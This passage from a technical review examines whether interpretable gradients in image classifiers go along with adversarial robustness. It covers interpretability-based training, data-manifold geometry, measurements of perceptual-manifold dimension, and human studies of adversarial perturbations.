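However, some of the crude targets' benefit may come from their smoothness rather than from what the pictures show. If a class's gradient always points along rₜ − x, the direction in which the distance from x to rₜ shrinks fastest, then the class's score depends only on that distance. When rₜ is one fixed picture, such a score can change slowly and smoothly whatever the picture shows. One arbitrary photograph of a frog is a poor guide to frogs in general, yet it gave more robustness than the nearest photograph in both tests.

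### Copying explanations and keeping them stable

Noack, Ahern and colleagues, in *Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried to separate such influences. Their paper extends the one from 2019 that called the relationship in this direction obscure. Their loss has separate terms for direction and size:

L = L_class − λ_d cos(J, I) + λ_m ‖J‖.

Here J is the gradient of the correct class's score, and I is a target map for that image. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. They averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and set the smaller values to zero.

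For comparison, they shuffled the pixels of these maps, took maps from an ordinary network, and trained networks with only a penalty on gradient size. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for networks with a clean accuracy of about 85%, attacked with 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps from a robust network | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| The same maps, shuffled | 29.19% | 1.87% |
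| Maps from an ordinary network | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Small gradients only | 32.27% | 2.51% |

This is fairly good evidence that the content of the maps matters. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each map. Robustness fell as they shuffled more pixels, even though the gradients shrank, so gradient size can't explain the drop.

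The shuffled maps are not a perfect control, because the networks were also less able to match them. A network may gain little from a target it can't learn, whether or not the target is meaningful. The useful maps also came from a robust network, so they may have passed on its robustness in ways unrelated to their appearance. For this reason, Ganz and colleagues didn't take targets from robust networks. Noack and colleagues reply that removing noise from the maps usually helped, and that on handwritten digits their network sometimes did better than the one that supplied the maps. At the largest budget, their network scored 11.52% and the other scored 5.46%.

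Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, trained image classifiers to keep their explanations stable under attack. The explanations were class activation maps, which show how much each region of an image contributes to a class's score. The training method searched for the perturbation that would change these maps most and penalised the change.

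With suitable scaling, the values in a class's map add up to that class's score. If the correct class leads a rival by a margin m, a successful attack has to close that gap by lowering the correct class's score, raising the rival's, or both, so the two maps together must change by at least m. If no perturbation within the budget can change them that much, none can make the rival win.

This argument doesn't require people to understand the maps, because an unreadable map that stays the same protects the classifier just as well as a readable one. The method also searches over perturbed images during training, which makes it closely related to adversarial training, so it is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

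On 200 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, two versions of the method reached 27% and 29%, against 17% for adversarial training. But 17% is very low for adversarial training; Ganz and colleagues got 38% with it under a stronger set of attacks. Penalising changes in the correct class's map alone gave 6.5%, about the same as no defence, as expected if the protection comes from controlling both scores.

Noack and colleagues used projected gradient descent to get these figures, as did Boopathy and colleagues. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that relying on this attack has led researchers to overestimate robustness. Both groups' absolute figures might therefore be lower if measured with AutoAttack, even if the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

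### Meaningful gradients with little robustness

Networks can also have aligned gradients with very little robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Even with a budget of 1/255, the gradients followed the content of the images. Attacks at 32/255 turned cats into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars, whereas attacks on an ordinary network produced noise.

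The network trained at 1/255 matched the ordinary one's accuracy on clean images, about 91%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.53%. That figure comes from ten steps of projected gradient descent, so a stronger attack might lower it.

By the usual standard, this network is a counterexample to the strict hypothesis. It is a clearer counterexample than the multi-scale classifier or ME-Net because it is an ordinary network that doesn't randomise its input.

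The network does have some robustness. At 4/255 it scored 34.33%, while the ordinary network scored 0.01%. The hypothesis doesn't give a budget, so it could still hold if aligned gradients guarantee robustness only against very small changes. But that would make it a much weaker claim, because nearly every network resists a small enough change. Aggarwal and colleagues found meaningful gradients at every training budget, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 4.53% to 47.37% as the budget grew. Meaningful gradients seem to indicate that a network has some robustness, but not how much.

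### Alignment or smaller gradients?

It isn't obvious how meaningful gradients could protect a network, because an attacker can follow a gradient whether or not it looks like anything. If m is the correct class's margin over its nearest rival and g is the gradient of that margin, a small perturbation δ again changes the margin by about g · δ. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker can lower the margin by as much as ε‖g‖₂, and with an L-infinity budget by as much as ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The attack therefore succeeds at roughly

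ε = m / ‖g‖.

For an L2 attacker, the direction of g no longer matters, so alignment can help only if the gradient is also smaller relative to the margin or stays steady as the image changes. Against an L-infinity attacker, alignment can also help by concentrating the gradient on fewer pixels. Spreading the gradient evenly over a quarter of the pixels, such as those along edges, instead of all of them halves ‖g‖₁ for the same L2 length.

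Meaningful gradients might be smaller because meaningful features can differ more between classes. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs differ by 10 units along some broad shape, but by only 0.1 along a fine pattern. A network that needs to separate their scores by 5 can use a slope of 0.5 along the shape or a slope of 50 along the pattern. Training it to use the shape makes its gradient a hundred times smaller. In that case, alignment works by making gradients smaller, so the reduction isn't just a side effect.

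Noack and colleagues found that training for interpretability gave more robustness than penalising gradient size directly, even though the penalty produced smaller gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that this penalty works badly in networks built from ReLUs, simple units whose slope jumps at zero. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% robust accuracy with ReLUs and 30.00% with smooth units. With adversarial training, changing the units made a difference of only one percentage point. Noack and colleagues' analysis assumes ReLUs, so they probably compared interpretability training with a weak version of the gradient penalty.

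Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then made the comparison in a modern network with smooth units. They trained one version to have small gradients and another to point its class gradients towards the edges in each image, with no penalty on gradient size. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the correlation between gradient strength and edges.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation with edges |
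|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Gradients aligned with edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
| Small gradients | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 |

Aligning gradients with edges made the network much more robust, which supports the looser hypothesis on a much harder dataset than CIFAR-10. But training for small gradients improved robustness considerably more, with slightly higher clean accuracy, and also made the gradients follow edges, though this was not a training objective. The network with the strongest alignment was the least robust of the three defended ones. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' small-gradient network scored 39.60% at 8/255 and Ganz and colleagues' best aligned network scored 23.97%, both with clean accuracy of about 78%. Both were 18-layer residual networks, though their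 training differed in other ways.

Edges are a crude stand-in for meaning, so a better target might close the gap. The comparison of gradient sizes also leaves out the edge-trained network. If its gradients are much smaller than the ordinary network's, small gradients could explain its 35% as well.

Two other attempts at edge alignment failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, training didn't converge. When they used saliency maps, which show the strength of the gradient at each pixel but not its sign, the maps came to match the edges, but the network wasn't robust. Its gradient changed sign over very short distances, which the maps can't show. So saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation, can look sensible even when the network is fragile.

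In principle, even the full class gradients can mislead. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, they can add the same function h(x) to the score of every class. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the network's answers and adversarial examples stay the same. But every class gradient now includes ∇h, which could be a picture of anything. Meaningful class gradients therefore can't guarantee robustness by themselves. Adding h(x) doesn't affect attacks that raise a class's probability, which Ganz and colleagues used to check their networks.

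A better control would remove only the targets' meaning. Ganz and colleagues' method could use a scrambled representative for each class, with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph but nothing recognisable in it. Unlike maps with freshly shuffled pixels, one fixed pattern per class should be about as easy to learn as a photograph. If networks trained on the scrambled targets were just as robust under AutoAttack, smoothness would explain the benefit. If they were much less robust at the same clean accuracy, the targets' meaning would matter, and measuring m/‖g‖ would show whether meaningful targets help by making gradients smaller.

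### Newer attempts

Newer training methods haven't settled the question. In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) train a network so that the gradient of its loss points in the same direction as the input, and do the same with the activations of its early layers. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 74.57% under projected gradient descent, compared with 24.62% for their adversarially trained network. But under a targeted attack of the kind included in AutoAttack, it scored 19.35%, compared with 28.04% for the adversarially trained network.

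A gap of 55 points between two gradient attacks suggests that the first one missed many adversarial examples. The AutoAttack results are also implausible, at about 86% for every network, including the undefended one. AutoAttack includes the targeted attack that had already reduced the undefended network to 0%, so it should have done the same. The type of alignment is also odd, because a gradient that copies a photograph of a horse will look like a horse but won't show what would make the horse look like a dog.

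Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, put a generative model on top of an ordinary pretrained network. They report strong robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, along with correlations between robustness and measures of interpretability. A related preprint, *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), says that better interpretability improves robustness. But adding a generative model can change both properties at once, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

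## Geometry: which inputs a network accepts as a class

Adversarial training and gradient penalties make a network's gradients meaningful, although they treat every direction in pixel space alike and include nothing about what people can recognise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain this effect by where photographs lie in the space of all images. Salvatore and colleagues later explored the rest of that space, where networks confidently label a vast variety of noise as cats and trucks.

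### On and off the data manifold

Almost any random choice of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a thin part of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. If the manifold has k dimensions, a small step from a photograph in any of k independent directions leads to another plausible photograph, in which a pear is slightly rounder, for example, or the light is warmer. A step in one of these directions is an on-manifold perturbation. A step at right angles to all of them is an off-manifold perturbation, and it adds something photographs don't contain, such as faint static.

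A network's gradient g splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and by the Pythagorean theorem

‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖².

Srinivas and colleagues prove that when someone adds very faint random noise to a photograph, the off-manifold part of the noise causes a share ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖² of the network's response, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input and g_off is the off-manifold part of g. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because faint noise u changes the output by about g · u. A network that responds mostly to on-manifold changes, a property called off-manifold robustness, must therefore have a gradient that points along the manifold. Following such a gradient turns a photograph into something that still resembles a photograph, so people would plausibly recognise the change.

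Robust training could produce this property as a side effect. A penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of penalties on the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient. The network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell cats from dogs, because photographs of the two differ along the manifold. It can lose the off-manifold gradient without fitting the training photographs any worse, because they don't vary in those directions. The penalty should therefore remove the off-manifold part first. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it.

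They also connect it to the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows exactly how probable every image is within every class. If the classes are equally common, it gives class i the probability p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j), and the gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

Each term on the right points along the data manifold, so the whole gradient does too. Anything unrelated to the class cancels. If cats and dogs appear on the same lawns, the lawn contributes equally to every term, and because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, these contributions cancel and leave only the animal. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients look meaningful exactly when they are limited to the parts of an image that distinguish the classes.

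### Too little robustness and too much

This account predicts that gradients are meaningful only over a middle range of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues call a network weakly robust if it is accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold changes. A network in the middle range, which they call Bayes-aligned, has lost most of that sensitivity but kept its accuracy. If training suppresses the gradient further, the network becomes excessively robust and also stops responding to the on-manifold changes that separate the classes.

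To test this, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, supplied 128 on-manifold directions for each photograph. They added noise along those directions or at right angles to them and measured how much the classifier's output changed. They scored each gradient by comparing it with the change a diffusion model would make to the image, using an automatic measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

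With little robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, left on-manifold sensitivity about the same, and made the gradients more like the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less meaningful again. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the gradients also became more meaningful and then less so as training got stronger.

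The autoencoder limits how accurately this experiment can separate on-manifold from off-manifold. With 128 numbers for each image, it is likely to keep broad shapes and lose fine detail, so what the experiment labels "off-manifold" may largely be fine detail.

Whether the excessively robust networks are exceptions to the converse depends on what "robust" means. A classifier that labels everything "frog" is completely insensitive to attack, yet its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a network whose clean accuracy has collapsed also has low robust accuracy. If the converse refers to robust accuracy, these networks need not contradict it.

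The theory supports the hypothesis less, because alignment depends on the ratio between the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts, while robustness depends on the gradient's total size relative to the margin. Suppose the on-manifold part has length 1 and the off-manifold part has length 10. Training could shrink the off-manifold part to 0.5 or enlarge the on-manifold part to 20. Either change reduces the off-manifold share of the squared length from 99% to 20%, so the gradient becomes equally well aligned. But its total length falls from 10 to 1.1 in the first case and rises to 22 in the second. A gradient penalty pushes training towards the first case, which would explain why alignment and robustness usually occur together even though alignment isn't sufficient for robustness.

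### An optimal classifier can be fragile

The Bayes-optimal classifier isn't always robust either. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built synthetic sets of faces and digits from known probability distributions so they could calculate the optimal classifier exactly. Its robustness depended on whether the classes varied by similar amounts away from their manifolds.

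Suppose two classes differ only in how much they vary along one direction. Both have a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first class and 1 for the second. An image at zero almost certainly belongs to the first class. At about 0.03, the second class becomes more probable, because images in the first class are rarely that far from zero. The optimal classifier must therefore change its answer after a shift so small that people might not see it.

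With unequal variation of this kind, getting the optimal classifier to label a "male" face "female" took an average L2 change of 0.9, which was nearly invisible. When Richardson and Weiss made the variation equal, the average change needed was 3.3, and the attacks visibly changed the faces. Of the two classifiers, the more robust one was also the one with meaningful attacks, as both the hypothesis and its converse would predict.

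Ordinary networks trained on the equal-variation data were fragile on all 15 datasets. For smiling faces, fooling the network took an average change of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. The RBF support vector machine, an older method that compares each new image with stored examples, reached 2.23 on the same data, so the data didn't make the networks' fragility inevitable. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* also proposes a cause in training: some classes can be separated robustly only with the help of subtle off-manifold features, which standard training learns slowly or incompletely. If so, a network can have too little off-manifold information as well as being too sensitive to off-manifold changes.

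### The perceptual manifold

These results all concern small changes to photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked further from photographs in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) and found images that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks label as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues asked how varied such images are.

They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as every image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

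PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of pixel values. To draw a sample, they fill an image with uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise log p(c | x). After each step they clip the pixel values back to between 0 and 1, and they stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They collected a million samples.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. The samples vary by different amounts in different directions, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of their covariance matrix give the variance along each of D perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

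(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If three eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the third is 0.1 instead, the ratio is 2.1²/2.01, or about 2.2, so a direction with little variance adds little to the ratio. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it describes a set's shape but not its size.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the perceptual manifold of each class had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of the same class. A second measure, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8 and found over 130,000 dimensions for a standard ResNet50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP's manifolds were similarly high-dimensional,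 and a string of gibberish gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

The comparison with photographs overstates the gap between networks and people, because people also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs covered with static. Suppose the photographs of a class vary in 10 directions, with a variance of 20 in each. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every pixel value raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 26, though the object may well remain recognisable. But most of the gap remains after corrections of this size.

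### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes fragility, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. In each of the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, nothing shortens the gap, so each adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that. When d is close to D and the ellipsoid is wide, almost no distance remains.

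They drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The table shows the formula applied to a CIFAR image, with a much smaller ellipsoid for comparison.

| Dimension d | Radius R | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.3 | 509 |
| 250 | 19.3 | 470 |
| 3,060 | 19.3 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |

The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it is rough at the high end. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with these radii, it gives about 11, while Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. Both figures are far below 512, the expected squared distance between two random images, but above 3, the largest squared distance an attacker can cover within 8/255.

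The last row shows that distance depends on size as well as dimension. A small ellipsoid that extends in every dimension can be as far away as a wide one with only 250. The participation ratio doesn't measure size. A cube with half the side length of the full image space has the same participation ratio, 3,072, but only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume. Salvatore and colleagues say that a 3,060-dimensional manifold fills nearly all of image space. That can't be true of volume, because a network can't give two classes a probability above 0.9 on the same image, so ten classes can fill at most a tenth of the space each on average.

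However, a region can come close to most of the space without filling it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review a theorem that applies to any classifier in which no class covers more than half of image space, no matter how it was trained. By the theorem's formula, less than 0.7% of noise images can lie inside a given class's region and more than an L2 distance of 1 from its edge. With ten classes, at least 93% of noise images must therefore have a differently labelled image within a distance of 1.

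The theorem implies little about photographs, because they are concentrated in tiny regions. According to another theorem that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows. They compared the same photographs at different resolutions and found this kind of shrinkage in real image classes. Yet attacks became easier as the resolution rose, and aiming at a particular class was only slightly harder than causing any error. High dimension evidently makes attacks easier, but it doesn't guarantee that they succeed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design of the networks or the way geometry interacts with the data.

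### The comparison of 18 networks

If excess dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, none trained to have low-dimensional manifolds. Both measures of dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. Lower-dimensional manifolds were also further from random noise, with squared distances of about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and nearly zero for the highest-dimensional ones. They plot these correlations but don't give coefficients. The pattern was similar for robust ImageNet networks.

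Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250. The ratio varied between classes, and only the classes with the lowest ratios produced recognisable samples. The table describes the four networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues discuss in most detail.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
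| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Horse, dog and deer |

The nearest-neighbour measure fits this pattern less neatly. Its reported figures include values above 2,000 for three of the five recognisable classes. These are probably misprints, since one such value would lift a ten-class average above the 150 reported for the most robust networks.

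Salvatore and colleagues also compared the directions that account for 90% of the variance in photographs of a class with an equal number of the most important directions in the network's manifold. Their alignment score is the average cosine of the angles between the two sets, which would be 1 if they spanned the same space. The score was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. So a robust network's manifold can have far fewer dimensions and still not vary in the same ways as photographs.

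This result is compatible with the finding that robust networks have on-manifold gradients, because the two concern different distances. Srinivas and colleagues measured responses to small changes in photographs, while Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole space, where heavy static evidently reduces a robust network's confidence. If a network ignored off-manifold changes of every size, it would keep calling a photograph a cat however much static someone added. Given 128 on-manifold directions, its perceptual manifold would then extend in more than 2,900 directions.

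### Reading a correlation across networks

The 18 networks are not independent tests, because nearly all the robust ones got their robustness from some form of adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise the robustness separately.

The fixed threshold is another possible cause. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give 60–70% confidence on photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary photographs from a robust network's perceptual manifold but includes most of them in a standard network's. Multiplying all of a network's scores by about 1.6 raises a confidence of 65% to 90% if the other nine classes are tied. This would enlarge the perceptual manifold without changing any labels or the robust accuracy. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold by its usual confidence on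 photographs.

The title *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* claims more than a correlation can support. For example, a classifier could label an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the average by only 0.03, so the classifier is robust on any photograph whose average isn't close to 0.5. Yet each class includes about half of all noise images, and so has nearly 3,072 dimensions. Robustness therefore doesn't require low dimension in general, though it may for classes such as "cat", which people apply to a tiny fraction of possible images.

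A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds, without adversarial training, and then measure their robust accuracy. If it rose, dimension would be a plausible cause of robustness; otherwise, low dimension would look like a by-product of adversarial training. The experiment would also help separate this explanation from superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions and that the overlap makes them fragile.

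### How much of the dimension comes from the search

Gradient ascent from noise finds the parts of a perceptual manifold that are easiest to reach from noise, so it doesn't sample the manifold evenly. A tiny change to the noise is enough to raise a fragile network's confidence above 0.9, so the finished sample is almost identical to the noise it started from and keeps nearly all of that noise's dimensions.

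The numbers fit this explanation closely. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples makes the participation ratio too low. When every pixel value is known, their formula reduces to

1/measured ratio ≈ 1/number of samples + 1/true ratio.

With a million samples, pure white noise would therefore measure about 3,063 on CIFAR and 130,800 on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the standard networks, so by this measure the images those networks accept are practically indistinguishable from the starting noise.

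If every search instead started from the same grey square and took the same steps, every sample would be the same picture, and the set of samples would have dimension zero. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on the search. The dimension and distance results are also not separate confirmations of the theory, because when a search ends close to where it began, the distance is short and the samples keep the dimension of the starting noise, whatever the rest of the perceptual manifold looks like.

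Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from photographs. These distances were slightly shorter than the distances from noise, and the two were closely correlated across networks. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it doesn't test the dimension.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, provide better evidence that the manifolds are high-dimensional, using a search that doesn't start from noise. They started from a training photograph of another class and searched only along d random directions. Two flat sets in a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if a search in d directions can reliably reach a class, the class has an effective dimension of about D − d. All ten CIFAR-10 classes had effective dimensions above 3,000.

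But the same work found the opposite relation to robustness. Networks that coped better with random noise and common corruptions had higher-dimensional classes. More training data and wider networks also raised the dimension, while averaging several networks lowered it. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper doesn't discuss the earlier result. The two results could both hold if resisting random noise differs from resisting attacks, or if the cutting method's result depends partly on a class's size. Until someone applies both methods to the same networks, whether higher dimension goes with more or less robustness will depend on the kind of robustness and how dimension is measured.

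### What the samples say about interpretability and robustness

The samples only partly support the converse, because even the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures for only a few classes. Aggarwal and colleagues' barely robust network had meaningful gradients, but that test started from photographs. Starting from noise is much harder, because the network has to create the whole object rather than change an existing one.

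This evidence supports the hypothesis more than most of the other evidence does. Among these four networks, the ones that drew recognisable objects from plain noise were also the most robust. The search used no summed resolutions or random shifts, so it was closer to the unaided search that a fair version of the hypothesis requires. But Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that mask gradients, because sampling from them would have taken too much computation. This excluded the most likely counterexamples, such as the multi-scale classifier.

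The search matters for CLIP too, since Salvatore and colleagues' CLIP samples all look like noise, while Fort and Whitaker's look like scenes. Salvatore and colleagues also required a match score of 0.6 for CLIP, but photographs of cats score only about 0.3 for "an image of a cat", so their manifold for a cat leaves out ordinary photographs of cats.

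## What human observers see in the perturbations

Researchers themselves judged most of the pictures discussed so far, usually knowing what each one was meant to show. A better test is to show attacked images to other people and record what they see. In such tests, attacks on robust networks often changed people's answers, while attacks on ordinary networks had little or no effect. But in the most demanding experiment, published in 2026, the boundaries between classes still differed between robust networks and people.

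### Two images and a lecture audience

In a demonstration at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, Fort showed a lecture audience two images attacked with perturbations of at most 8/255. The audience chose from a short list of classes and agreed with the multi-scale classifier about both images.

This demonstration lacks most of what an experiment needs. Fort doesn't say how he chose the images, how many people answered or which classes were on the list. The choice of images matters because Zhang and colleagues found both recognisable and unrecognisable perturbations for this defence, so two examples could illustrate either case. Fort also doesn't mention unaltered photographs for comparison, and some CIFAR photographs are hard to identify even unaltered because they are only 32 pixels wide. A short list also makes agreement easier, since someone guessing has one chance in four of matching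 the classifier on a list of four classes, but one in a hundred on the full CIFAR-100 list.

The demonstration does establish that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see in a small photograph. It can't show how often.

### Attacks on ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks on several ordinary networks at once could also bias people's answers. According to *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), this worked only when people saw each image very briefly, followed by another pattern to cut off further processing. Under those conditions, people identified only about 65% of the unaltered images correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

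Yuan and colleagues repeated the attack without the severe time limit. They attacked 14 networks together, trying to make human faces look like monkey faces, monkey faces look like human faces, and noise look like a human face. People saw each image for a second and a half and had unlimited time to answer. The attacks had essentially no effect on their answers, even at the largest size tested, an easily visible root-mean-square change of about 28 of the 255 steps. Blending in a picture from the target class worked best in two of the three tasks.

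A later talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reports that subtle perturbations designed against several networks bias people's choices, and that larger perturbations bias them more. This need not conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. If people must choose which of two images looks more like a truck, a slight preference will show up over many trials even if nobody would call either image a truck.

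### Attacks on robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made a comparison missing from the lecture demonstration, attacking one ordinary ResNet50 and three adversarially trained ones from the same starting photographs. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. They mixed in unaltered photographs, and corrected the results using an estimate of how often each person answered at random.

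The most effective perturbations came from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3. When the attack used a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Random noise and perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people at the same size. The results differed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on people seeing the image only briefly.

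Targeted attacks are a more informative test of whether perturbations are interpretable, because other attacks could change someone's answer just by making a dog unrecognisable. With a budget of 30, people chose the attacker's target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The ordinary network's targeted attacks had no effect, and blending in photographs of the target at the same budget didn't work either.

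The budget is large by the standards of robustness research. These images have 150,528 values, so an L2 change of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps out of 255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 limits the L2 change to about 6. But 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, typically about 130, so the attacker can't replace the photograph with an unrelated one. It is also far smaller, relative to the image, than the changes that turned a pear into two apples.

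This is the best available evidence for the converse, because the networks shared an architecture but differed in how robust their training made them, and the people judging didn't know the target. However, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 affected people more than those from the networks trained with 1 or 10, so the effect didn't grow steadily with robust training. This fits Srinivas and colleagues' idea that gradients are most meaningful over a middle range of robustness.

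Nobody can compute gradients for a human visual system, so Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network, trained in the same way as the attacked one but from a different random start. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as this network's.

The forced choice may also overstate how recognisable the images are. People chose the target 70% of the time when the attacks started from random noise, more often than when the attacks started from photographs. Yet Gaziv and colleagues say that for some classes the images made from noise often weren't convincing. A faint resemblance to a crab is enough to make "crab" the best of nine options. Salvatore and colleagues set a harder test by asking for a recognisable object, which may partly explain why so few of the images their networks generated from noise passed.

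Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) reversed the attack in *L-WISE*, adjusting photographs of animals to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. People choosing among 16 animals became more accurate as the perturbation grew. Standard lighting and contrast enhancements didn't help, although they changed the images more. This rules out the explanation that the earlier result arose only because robust networks are good at finding ways to spoil a picture, since a perturbation that makes a dog easier to recognise must contain something people use to recognise dogs.

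Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach people to distinguish unfamiliar moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. One kind of moth has distinctive wing spots, which the network enlarged. Learners who trained on such images, with easier examples first, later beat guessing on unaltered images by a margin 33–72% larger than that of people who trained normally. Part of the gain may come from the order of the examples, but people evidently didn't learn from the perturbations to look for features that real photographs lack.

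### What people see within the usual CIFAR budget

Large perturbations show where a network's gradients lead, but robust accuracy depends on perturbations of at most 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied these smaller perturbations in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They collected all 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their CIFAR-10 model, which had reached 73.71% on RobustBench. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people later classified the original photographs.

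Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21% on the attacked images, and the average fell by 25%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the attacks that fooled the model. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In the rest, people couldn't clearly see an object of the right class.

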